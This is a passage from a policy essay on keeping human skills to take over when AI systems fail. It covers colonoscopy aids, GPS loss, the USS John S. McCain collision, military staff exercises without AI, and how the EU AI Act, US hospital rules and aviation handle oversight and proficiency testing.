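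Colonoscopy drills are more difficult, because if CADe finds a growth in the recording afterwards, the patient may need a second examination. A colleague could watch the CADe screen during the procedure, as a supervisor might for a trainee, but this takes another person's time. Switching CADe off completely is easier to defend in a randomised trial, where patients have consented and the results could help many others. The Polish centres switched theirs off according to the date as part of a trial, not to give doctors practice.

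Consent also matters outside trials. Bennett and colleagues think that hospitals needn't tell each patient when AI helps with routine measurements, but may need to be more explicit when it influences a diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a hospital that plans to withhold a diagnostic tool so staff can practice without it should tell the patients affected and let them choose to have it used.

A hospital cannot ethically switch off its real network for a downtime drill. Pfenninger and colleagues ruled this out because it would endanger patients, and accepted that their drill might miss some hidden flaws as a result. But hospitals sometimes have to shut systems down anyway. One planned night-time shutdown lasted about 90 minutes, while the hospital had 1,936 inpatients and four emergency operations under way. Staff issued only 22 orders during that time. A hospital could send observers to shutdowns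 like this one to watch its staff work without the computers, at no extra risk to patients.

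## Running a military drill without the AI or the network

Armed forces also face downtime. They use the term "degraded operations" for work that continues after a fault or an enemy has jammed, damaged or cut off their networks, satellite navigation or software. Very little is known about how AI has affected the skills this work needs. No published study appears to have measured how well military staff did a task unaided both before and after adopting AI.

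A US Senate bill, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), would order such a study. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton introduced it in June. It would require the Secretary of Defense to measure people's performance before they use AI, while they use it and after they lose it. Researchers would also time how long people take to return to their starting level. The work would have to begin by August 2027, with long-term results due three years after the bill became law.

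According to Senator Kelly's office (2026), the 2027 defence authorisation bill includes key parts of this plan, such as an assessment of how AI affects essential skills. The office's summary doesn't mention measuring people's skills before they start using AI. This measurement is the most urgent part of the plan, because it is already too late to record a baseline for many of the staff who use Maven.

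In the meantime, the available research covers somewhat different questions. *Black Box Warfare* tested whether soldiers accept a machine's advice (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting aid and tried it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject the machine's advice, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. This is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, but an officer who distrusts a targeting aid may still be unable to build a target list without it.

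An anecdote in War on the Rocks (2026) comes closer to showing a person taking over when an AI system fails. In a training exercise, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to track a man who left by a side door with his head lowered and in a simple disguise. The system had given that camera a low priority. When another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him by his uneven walk. Besides skill, the analyst needed the independent clue and the original footage. The article presents the episode as an illustration rather than proof.

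*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a wider review, finds little evidence beyond the disputed Polish colonoscopy study, lessons from aviation and some small or correlational findings. Some planners are treating the risk as real anyway. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) advises the US Air Force to plan against a decline in analysts' ability to make sense of information, perhaps by building datasets for them to practise on.

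### Losing satellite navigation

Navigation is the best-documented case, because enemies already attack it and soldiers have an older method to return to. GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so an attacker can jam them by drowning them out with a transmitter on the same frequency. An attacker can also spoof GPS by imitating the satellites' signals, which makes the receiver show the wrong position. Spoofing is harder to recognize than jamming, so soldiers have to notice that something is wrong before they know to take over.

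Russian suppression of GPS in Ukraine spurred the US Army's work on new navigation equipment, as Demarest (2023) reported in *Suppressed GPS in Ukraine fuels development of US Army navigation tech*. One Army official said the war let the service measure its progress against a potential adversary's real capabilities. The Atlantic Council now advises US forces to assume that jamming, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons will disrupt their systems in the next major conflict.

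None of this shows how many soldiers could find their position with a map and compass after losing the signal. The earlier figure of 36% after 16 weeks without practice was estimated from a scoring sheet, without testing the soldiers.

A study at the University of Texas at Arlington may help with part of the question. *UTA examines risks of GPS reliance in military* (Davison, 2026) describes a one-year, $199,940 project led by the psychologists Steven Weisberg and Hunter Ball, due to start on 1 August. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) reports that volunteers explore a small virtual city with different kinds of navigation support. The researchers then remove the support and test how well the volunteers remember routes, buildings and landmarks. Eye-tracking shows what the volunteers looked at along the way. According to the Army Times story, the volunteers are undergraduates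 and the findings are due by summer 2027.

The study will measure what people learn about a place while a machine guides them through it. It won't show whether years of using GPS have weakened their map reading. A soldier needs to know his surroundings as well as how to read a map. Even a good map reader may be lost if he has followed an arrow for two hours and never looked up, much as Bainbridge's operator doesn't know the current state of the plant. Experience may not prevent this. Fabrikant (2024), in *How Do In-Car Navigation Aids Impair Expert Navigators’ Spatial Learning Ability?*, examined the problem in 24 experienced taxi drivers.

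Soldiers in a navigation drill should use GPS for the first part of the route and then lose it without warning. If they start with a map and compass, the drill tests only their map reading. Ball told Davison that people may behave differently beforehand if they know a tool might fail. A soldier who expects to lose GPS will probably watch the landmarks, so an announced drill would make the unit look better prepared than it is. Frequent surprise drills might encourage soldiers to watch landmarks on ordinary days too, though nobody has tested this.

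Some runs should imitate spoofing by leaving the device on and shifting the position it shows by, say, 500 metres. The instructor then counts how many soldiers notice that the screen shows a different hill from the one in front of them.

### The collision of USS John S. McCain

The investigations into a 2017 naval collision describe, almost minute by minute, how an attempted takeover can go wrong. Before dawn on 21 August, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Its steering involved no AI, and none of the steering machinery failed. The following account comes from the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

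At 5:19 a.m., the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold course while controlling the speed. He ordered the team to leave the steering with the helmsman and move the throttles to the lee helm, the station beside him. In the confusion, the steering moved to the lee helm too, and nobody noticed. The transfer centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it one to four degrees to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to drift left. His controls no longer steered the ship, and he reported a loss of steering.

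The commanding officer ordered the ship slowed to 10 knots and then to 5. The two throttles were not "ganged", or linked to move together, and the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller shaft. The right one kept running at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship further left. Then a sailor in aft steering, a separate control station, took over without checking the rudder position there. The console was set to 33 degrees of left rudder, which made the turn sharper.

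About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the crew had regained control of the steering and matched the two shafts. By then the McCain was crossing in front of a tanker, the Alnic MC, and the two ships collided at about 5:24. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The crew were right that something was wrong, but they misdiagnosed it, and two of their corrections made it worse. This closely resembles Bainbridge's description of a novice who can't tell a fault from the effects of his own clumsy response.

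It is a poor example of deskilling, because many of those involved had never learned the console properly. Several had come temporarily from the cruiser USS Antietam, whose steering controls were significantly different. The most senior officer responsible for the training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between stations. The U.S. Navy found that no one on the bridge team, including the commanding officer and his deputy, had been properly trained to use the console in a steering emergency. A senior enlisted sailor later admitted in a plea agreement that he had not properly trained the watch on the touch-screen system (USNI News, 2018).

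The console was also badly designed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely, according to findings reprinted by PassageMaker. The crew had also put the steering in "backup manual" mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. Working by hand every day can therefore be an unsafe way to keep in practice, and it can be better to use the automatic mode routinely and practise the manual one in a simulator.

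### What a loss-of-steering drill should have covered

Every mistake in those five minutes suggests something to rehearse:

| What happened on the McCain | What a drill should have required |
|---|---|
| No one questioned the helmsman's report that he had lost steering | Find out from the console which station has control |
| The crew slowed only one shaft for 68 seconds | Slow both shafts and check both readings |
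| Aft steering took over with 33 degrees of left rudder ordered | Check the rudder order before taking control |
| The crew gave no whistle signal and did not radio nearby ships | One person warns other ships while the rest look for the fault |
| Several sailors were used to another ship's controls | Include everyone who will stand watch, borrowed sailors too |

The drill should have a short time limit, since a ship at 20 knots covers about 600 metres a minute. It should also mix real failures with false ones, because if every drill begins with a broken rudder, the crew will learn to assume the rudder is broken.

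False alarms seem to be common enough to matter. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes four near misses in which the steering hardware had not failed, but crews thought they had lost steering or misunderstood who or what was controlling the ship. In one, a mariner mistook his ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control from the bridge while another ship was alongside. In another, the compass display was wrong, and the crew made an emergency breakaway from a supply ship without checking the magnetic compass. They carried out the breakaway well enough to earn full marks in a drill scored only on execution, but it was the wrong response and a risky one.

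The same document tells crews to learn their own console, since Navy ships use more than 20 types, and to memorize the emergency steps. It also cites a Navy study suggesting that crews slip back into bad habits about six months after a frightening accident. This supports drilling at least twice a year, although the study concerns habits and does not measure skill fade.

The NTSB asked for written procedures for transferring control of steering and thrust between all the bridge stations, and for helmsmen to show they could do this before they qualified. The Navy was already taking its own measures by 2019, when it decided to return to physical throttles on its destroyers. There appear to be no public figures on whether crews now diagnose steering problems faster.

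Better drills alone might not have prevented the collision. The commanding officer had rejected advice from three of his officers to bring a more specialised navigation team to the bridge earlier. The Navy thought the collision would have been unlikely if he had brought in that team well before entering the strait.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea, and both aviators survived. As with the Patriot shootings, the wrong decision to fire does not by itself show that automation had weakened the crew's skills. To find out whether it had, investigators would have to know what the crew could see at the time and how well similar crews identify aircraft with and without the same aids.

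### When the supplier goes

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic caused a different kind of loss. The network stayed up, the staff had some notice, and rival models were available. It was still difficult, partly because nobody had a full list of what the staff used Claude for.

Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reported in March that military planners were still using Anthropic's products, including in the Middle East. Anthropic officials learned only after the 3 January raid into Venezuela that the military had used their tools to plan it. One company official worried most that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. A former senior official said the leading AI companies could not give units the support they need to understand when the tools are reliable.

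If the supplier doesn't know how a unit uses its model, the unit has to find out. It could log every use for two weeks, including informal ones, and ask who could do each task by hand and how long it would take. For example, a planner might quietly use Claude to check fuel calculations and be the only person who knows that nobody else checks them.

The phase-out also gave the Pentagon a chance to collect some of the missing evidence. If units gave up Claude on different dates, it could have tested each one shortly before and after, and compared it with units that still had the model. That would have shown how much staff depended on Claude, though not how good they had been before they first used it. No such results appear to be public.

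### A staff exercise with the AI lost midway

Headquarters staff need their own drill because AI's uses now extend well beyond targeting. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that AI tools can help with almost any decision that depends on large amounts of varied data. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* calls for exams for people who use decision support in lethal operations and regular certification for units. A certification exercise would be a natural time to practice with the software switched off.

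*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) draws lessons from wargames about using AI in a headquarters. But no public account seems to describe an exercise in which the staff lost their AI halfway through and someone scored the result. The design below is an untested proposal.

Two teams, each of about ten people, work through two six-hour scenarios of similar difficulty on a closed training network with no connection to real weapons. Each team keeps its AI throughout one scenario and loses it after three hours in the other. One team starts with the uninterrupted scenario and the other with the interrupted one, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The organisers know the right answer to every report because they wrote the scenarios.

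The organisers choose what to remove based on the failure they want to rehearse. To imitate a supplier's withdrawal, they switch off only the model and leave the maps, messages and imagery. To imitate an attack on the network, they leave only radios, paper maps and whatever each team has stored locally. In a third version, the software keeps running but its data stops updating, and the organisers time how long the staff take to notice. The hotel exercise suggests checking in advance whether staff can still open the original footage or only the matches that the AI selected.

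After the loss, the staff have to produce these by hand:

| Deadline after the loss | Product | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | A list of targets already approved but not yet struck | Complete, with a decision to continue or hold each one |
| 30 minutes | A paper map of friendly units, enemy units and protected sites | Every entry shows the time of the last report |
| 60 minutes | A ranked list of urgent targets | Includes at least four of the organisers' top five |
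| Throughout | A short record for each new target | Two independent sources, a check for civilians and friendly units, and a named approver |
| 3 hours | A one-page order for the next phase | A subordinate unit can explain the plan back correctly |

The deadlines are guesses, and a unit should adjust them after its first attempt.

To score the exercise, the organisers compare the last three hours of the two scenarios. Suppose that ten reports arrive each hour and one team gets these results:

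| Last three hours | With AI | After losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports decided | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Wrong decisions | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions per hour | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Share of decisions that were wrong | 10% | 22% |

The staff made fewer mistakes per hour without AI, but only because they made so few decisions. Each decision was about twice as likely to be wrong. The unit should score errors per decision and count dangerous errors, such as approving a strike on a hospital, separately from missed enemy targets. As with any fallback for targeting, the staff should be allowed to work more slowly but not less well.

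With nine decisions, the difference in this example could easily be due to chance. Even a team that correctly rejected all 12 forbidden targets in an exercise could have a true error rate of up to 22%. If the team made no mistakes across five such exercises, with 60 forbidden targets in total, the upper limit would be about 5%.

The fall from 30 decisions to nine isn't evidence of deskilling either. Ten people would be slower without the software even if their skills were perfect, because it was doing much of the work. To detect deskilling, the organisers would need to run the manual half with comparable staff who have never used the software, or test the same staff before they start using it.

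### When to slow down or stop

A hospital can let mammograms queue, but targets move. If reports arrive faster than the staff can check them by hand, the staff soon find themselves checking places that the enemy has already left. When they work in order of arrival, the newest report has to wait

W = t × (a − c) ÷ c

hours, where t is the time since the loss in hours, a is the number of reports arriving each hour and c is the number that the staff can check. Suppose that ten reports arrive each hour and that a target's position is reliable for one hour:

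| Reports checked by hand each hour | Time until the wait reaches one hour |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 26 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours |

The team in the example, which checked three reports an hour, would be working on outdated ones within half an hour. Working faster would mean skipping checks, so the staff should drop old reports and take the most urgent new ones. The exercise should penalise a team that handles reports in the order they arrive, however carefully it checks each one.

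The fallback should be to hold off on a strike if staff don't know where nearby friendly units are, have no reliable list of protected sites, or have evidence only from the system they suspect is faulty. The rules should still let troops under fire defend themselves if they can see their attacker.

An enemy who learns that jamming halts every strike has more reason to jam, so a headquarters should apply these tests to each target instead of suspending all strikes. The headquarters should also name the officer on each shift who can order a halt, since a junior analyst may hesitate to stop an operation that a general wants to continue.

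Stopping also takes practice. On the McCain, slowing down was a reasonable order, but the crew slowed only one shaft, which turned the ship towards the tanker. In the staff exercise, the organisers could tell the team that three approved targets are now doubtful. The team would have to call off the strikes by radio, and the organisers would time how long the last firing unit took to confirm.

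## Writing the requirement into rules

A hospital or military headquarters could probably skip every test and drill described so far without breaking any rule about AI. Rules could require human oversight of the system, a plan for losing it, or proof that people can do the work without it. Lawmakers have mostly chosen oversight, and American hospitals must also plan for emergencies in general. Hardly any rules outside aviation require such proof.

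### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. *Article 14* of the Act requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

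The Act does not define that competence or require a test of it. A radiologist who has learned to use the software might count as competent even if she can no longer read a scan without it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since the trained physicians in Pakistan were still misled. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between suppliers and users. The supplier has to make it possible for users to be aware of the bias, but the hospital decides how many scans a reader must get through in an hour.

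The Act requires a way to stop the system safely but does not require a plan for who does the work afterwards. The Act can itself cause an outage, because a hospital must suspend a system's use and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to believe that the system endangers health even when staff follow the instructions. If the software had replaced almost half of the reading hours, as in the breast-screening example, a backlog would start that day.

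The Act does set a minimum number of people in one case, when software identifies someone remotely, for instance by matching a face on camera to a database. Two competent people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though police and border agencies can be exempt. This is a precedent for requiring a minimum number of staff who can take over when an AI system fails.

### What applies in December 2026

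The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

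Products already on sale may be exempt for longer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the high-risk rules to a system that was on the market before those dates only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private clinic could therefore keep using today's CADe for years without having to meet either article. Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on national law.

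One duty towards staff already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it to reduce the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning knowledge of AI's uses and risks. Now they only have to support its development. Under the new text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), nobody has to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This works against human fallback, which depends on specific people reaching a specific level.

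The oversight rules might never apply to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changing device law so that AI medical devices would no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Parliament and the Council of the EU declined to make that change in the Omnibus, as Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reported in May. But the revision of device law is a separate bill, and the industry association MedTech Europe calls it "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

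The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's duties where product law gives equal protection. These include the supplier's duty to make oversight possible (Article 14), but not a hospital's duty to use competent people (Article 26).

### American hospitals

US hospitals that take part in Medicare must have an emergency plan covering all kinds of hazards, train staff at least every two years and run two exercises a year, according to the regulation as it stood in February 2026 (reproduced by CustomsMobile). One exercise must normally be full-scale or test the hospital's actual functions, while the other can be a tabletop discussion. Inspectors generally review about four years of exercises, guided by *State Operations Manual Appendix Z* (2021) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

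A hospital could satisfy this rule by holding a flood drill and discussing how it would respond to a fire. Its staff have to show that they know the emergency procedures, but not that they can read a scan or check a prescription without software. The same regulation requires hospitals to inspect and test their emergency generators, and it would be reasonable to also require them to test whether staff can work without software.

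The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, also requires contingency planning. Hospitals need data backups, a recovery plan and procedures for protecting patient data while they work in emergency mode. Testing these plans has been "addressable", meaning a hospital can document why testing would be unreasonable and do something else. In January 2025, the health department proposed making tests compulsory and requiring plans to restore important systems within 72 hours. But the rule covers data, so a hospital could restore all its records on time and still have no staff who can interpret them without AI.

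The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has published separate advice on AI and outages. In 2023, it advised hospitals to prepare to go four weeks or more without critical technology after a cyberattack. Its 2025 guidance on AI, written with the Coalition for Health AI, recommends oversight by the hospital's leaders, monitoring of the tools, reporting of safety problems and staff training. That guidance is voluntary and doesn't include a test of how well staff work without AI. Accreditors could combine the two by asking hospitals which tasks no one on staff could do competently in the third week of an outage.

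The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as medical devices. Under a 2016 law, software is exempt if, among other conditions, it lets doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images is not exempt, so CADe needs FDA authorisation. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on which software is exempt.

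The exemption assumes that the doctor can review the software's diagnosis. Software can list every fact behind a diagnosis, but a doctor who never learned to weigh those facts can only check that the list looks sensible. The FDA is probably the wrong body to test whether doctors have this skill, because it mainly assesses products, while hospitals and licensing boards decide who is fit to practise.

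Courts may eventually put pressure on hospitals where regulators have not. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI use may have been a factor. But he points out that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. That uncertainty could make doctors defer to the software when they should question it. Lawsuits also come only after a patient has been harmed.

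### The armed forces

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European forces therefore depend on national policy and on the laws of war, which govern how they attack rather than how well their staff could work without software.

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires the services to train operators to understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

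The directive covers one kind of failure well. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not choose new targets by itself. This keeps the weapon safe, but it doesn't give the unit another way to do the job. The directive is also hard to apply to planning software because it deals with weapon systems. A headquarters that uses Maven to build a list of targets could satisfy the demand for human judgement by having a person approve every strike, even if nobody there could build the list by hand.

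Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a broader directive in November 2024. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) covers AI across the department, not only in weapons. It makes named senior officers responsible for the risks and expects teams to consider how people and AI will work together. It does not appear to set a standard for what those people must be able to do when the AI is unavailable.

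The bill by Senators Kelly and Cotton comes closest to the missing requirement, but it orders a study and would not require any unit to stay above a minimum. Studying first is sensible, because a minimum chosen today would be largely a guess.

The table compares these rules with those for airline pilots.

| Rule | A person oversees the system | Plan for losing it | Proof of unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|
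| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | Only a safe way to stop | No |
| US hospital emergency rule | Not covered | Yes, for emergencies in general | Only knowledge of procedures |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Not covered | Yes, for data | No |
| Joint Commission guidance on AI | Yes, but voluntary | In separate advice on cyberattacks | No |
| FDA policy on decision support | Assumes that the doctor can review the advice | No | No |
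| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for weapons | Limits what the weapon may do | No |
| UK JSP 936 | Yes | Through general risk management | No set test |
| US airline pilot rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How aviation does it

Civil aviation combines a recency requirement, regular tests, compulsory training and advice on everyday practice. A recency requirement obliges people to have performed a task within a set period to stay qualified for it. A US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A pilot who falls short must requalify, supervised by a check pilot (an experienced pilot authorised to test others), and handle a simulated engine failure on take-off.

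Pilots also take proficiency checks. Captains have a check or simulator training about every six months. If a pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner can give them extra training on the spot. A pilot who still can't do it may not fly for the airline until they pass.

Training in manual flying became compulsory more recently. In 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, after the captain responded wrongly to a stall warning, and 50 people died. Congress ordered better training the next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its rule in 2013, and airlines had to comply by March 2019. Pilots now practise flying by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through instrument departures and arrivals. They use a simulator because some of these exercises would be dangerous in a real aircraft.

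For ordinary flights, the FAA relies on advice. Since 2013 it has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, and in 2022 it published fuller guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path. The US transport department's inspector general found in 2016 that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand, and therefore whether they were following its advice.

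The recency requirement is also weaker than it looks, because a pilot can meet it by switching off the autopilot shortly before touchdown. The German long-haul captains landed often enough to meet it comfortably, yet a quarter of them flew outside the licence limits in the simulator. The proficiency check is needed to show whether someone can do a task well, since counting repetitions shows only that they have done it lately.

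These rules depend on an expensive system in which regulators approve the simulators and authorise the examiners, and airlines pay pilots for time spent training. Each pilot usually flies one type of aircraft, with published limits for speed, height and course. A doctor, by contrast, may use a dozen AI tools, any of which could change with the next update. No single agency licenses the doctor, approves the software and inspects the hospital.

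Diagnosis is also harder to divide into units. Every landing uses most of the skills a pilot needs to land, but an endoscopist who finds adenomas in 28.4% of patients has a 37% chance of finding none in three colonoscopies. Judging that doctor from everyday results alone would take years. Test cases partly solve the problem for images, where a biopsy can show the right answer. They work less well for a patient with five illnesses and vague symptoms, because good doctors may disagree about what to do.

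Military command is even less like flying, because an enemy tries to make the standard response fail and a sound decision can still end badly. Examiners can check whether a staff verified its targets and kept its map up to date, but they have no published limits for judging whether the plan was wise. It can also be hard to tell a general that the headquarters failed.

### Closer precedents in medicine

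Some medical rules are closer to what a human fallback needs. The US regulation on patients' rights requires staff who physically restrain patients to demonstrate competence during orientation, before they first restrain anyone, and periodically afterwards. The hospital must record the result in each staff member's file.

To stay qualified to work alone, US radiologists who interpret mammograms must read at least 960 every two years. Those who fall behind have to read up to 240 under direct supervision before working alone again. But the rule doesn't distinguish between scans read with AI and without it, so a radiologist could meet the quota while letting the software do much of the searching.

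Regulators could fix this fairly easily by requiring radiologists to record one in eight of those readings before opening the AI's result. That is 120 scans over two years, or five a month. This would guarantee some practice but not accurate readings, so it would work best alongside a test. Britain's breast-screening service already has its readers assess sets of difficult mammograms with known answers, through a scheme called PERFORMS.

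### A model requirement

The following text is an untested proposal for a hospital or a military headquarters:

1. **Task.** The organisation lists each task that needs a human fallback and the longest interruption it can tolerate. The regulator or higher command may add tasks to the list.
2. **Unaided standard.** The organisation sets the standard before it starts using the system. If it already uses the system, it bases the standard on comparable people who do not.
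3. **Test interval.** Everyone who counts towards the fallback takes a test without the system at a stated interval, on cases they have not seen. Someone from outside the department marks it.
4. **Minimum staffing.** The organisation keeps enough people who currently meet the standard to stay within the interruption it can tolerate.
5. **Consequence of failing.** A person who fails may keep working with the system but does not count towards the fallback until they pass. An organisation that falls below its minimum reports this within 30 days. Within 90 days, it restores the number, arranges for someone else to do the work, or takes on less of it.

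For two of the tasks discussed earlier, the details might be:

| | Screening mammograms | Urgent military targets |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Read scans without AI | Decide on targets without the targeting software |
| Unaided standard | Find 80% of cancers; recall no more than 8 of 40 healthy women | Two sources and a civilian check for every target; approve no forbidden target |
| Test interval | Six months, with practice sessions in between | Six months, and after a large change of staff |
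| Minimum staffing | No extra wait above five working days in a ten-day outage | Enough people on each shift for the share of targets the commander has set |
| Consequence of failing | A qualified colleague also reads the person's scans | Higher command records the unit as unready to work without the software |

The earlier breast-screening example shows how the staffing clause would work. With a 10% margin, the longest extra wait was 3.8 days. Suppose 20 radiologists share the work equally. If three of them fail the test and cannot help in an outage, that wait rises to 4.8 days, which is still within the limit. If four fail, it rises to 5.1 days, which is over the limit, and the hospital has to act.

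Even if the hospital fails only people who do badly on two sets in a row, as in the AI-off sessions, about 4% of radiologists who meet the standard will fail each test by bad luck. A department of 20 such radiologists would see one or two undeserved failures a year with two tests annually, and about three with four tests. The practice sessions should therefore not count, and failing should lead to retraining rather than a suspended licence.

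The requirement lets a hospital keep using its AI when staff fail, because switching off a good cancer-detection system would harm patients. Airlines ground a pilot who fails, but another pilot can take the flight. The requirement includes a second reader because people with weaker skills of their own may also be more easily misled by bad advice.

This text covers taking over from an AI system but not noticing its errors. A regulator could add a clause requiring hospitals to plant errors in routine work and score each department as a whole on whether its staff notice them. Trying this in a few hospitals first would be wise, since the benefit is unproven.

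Some authorities could adopt a version of the requirement without a new law. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, and could interpret "necessary competence" to include unaided performance on tasks that need a fallback. In the United States, Medicare's rules already require staff to demonstrate competence in restraining patients, so a similar condition for AI would fit alongside that one. Armed forces could add the test to the exercises they use to certify units.

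### Cost, box-ticking and delay

Testing takes staff away from patients, but in screening it takes little time. At a minute per scan plus half an hour for review, a set of 60 scans takes about an hour and a half. Two tests and two practice sessions a year would take 20 radiologists a total of 120 hours, and repeat tests might add 12. In the earlier example, AI saved 44 hours of reading a day, so the programme would use about three days' savings each year.

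The staffing clause could cost much more, because a hospital might have to keep scan readers it had hoped to do without. This is part of the cost of relying on the software, and the hospital should know about it before cutting the posts. If the hospital finds the cost too high, it can arrange for another provider to read the scans, as long as that provider doesn't depend on the same system.

Small clinics would struggle to build the tests. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year finds perhaps 25 to 32 cancers, barely enough for one test set. A national body would have to supply the cases, which would also stop hospitals from choosing easy ones. Military exercises take more staff time. Two teams of ten working through two six-hour scenarios use 240 hours, not counting the organisers' time.

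Box-ticking is a more serious objection because it already happens. A commentator writing for the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, found that companies asked to show competent oversight under Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart. A hospital could easily game the proposed rule in similar ways, by setting a low standard, leaving awkward tasks off its list or coaching its staff on old test cases.

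Outside marking, unseen cases and the regulator's power to add tasks should make this harder. The regulator should also inspect the scores, because a certificate that training took place doesn't show whether it worked. For open-ended work such as intelligence analysis, some box-ticking may be unavoidable until someone develops a convincing test. It would be better to leave such tasks out of a binding rule at first than to certify people on a test that reveals little about their ability.

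Sánchez also wants hospitals to audit how well their staff work without AI, but calls this a proposal that needs evaluation rather than a finding. That is a good reason to begin with a pilot. If hospitals that run the tests handle outages no better than those that don't, regulators should drop the requirement.

A badly designed rule could also keep helpful tools from patients. In the Swedish trial, AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women screened. If a clinic that screens 5,000 women a year put off such a system for six months while it wrote a fallback plan, it would miss three or four cancers or diagnose them late.

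The proposed rule shouldn't cause a delay that long. Testing each reader without the AI takes an afternoon, and the clinic can do this while buying and installing the software. It can then start using the AI even if some readers fail. The list need not include tasks that can safely wait or that people could never do by hand.

Regulators could still cause delays by demanding standards that do not exist yet. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were late. A fallback rule should start with tasks that already have good test cases, such as mammography, and add others as tests become available.
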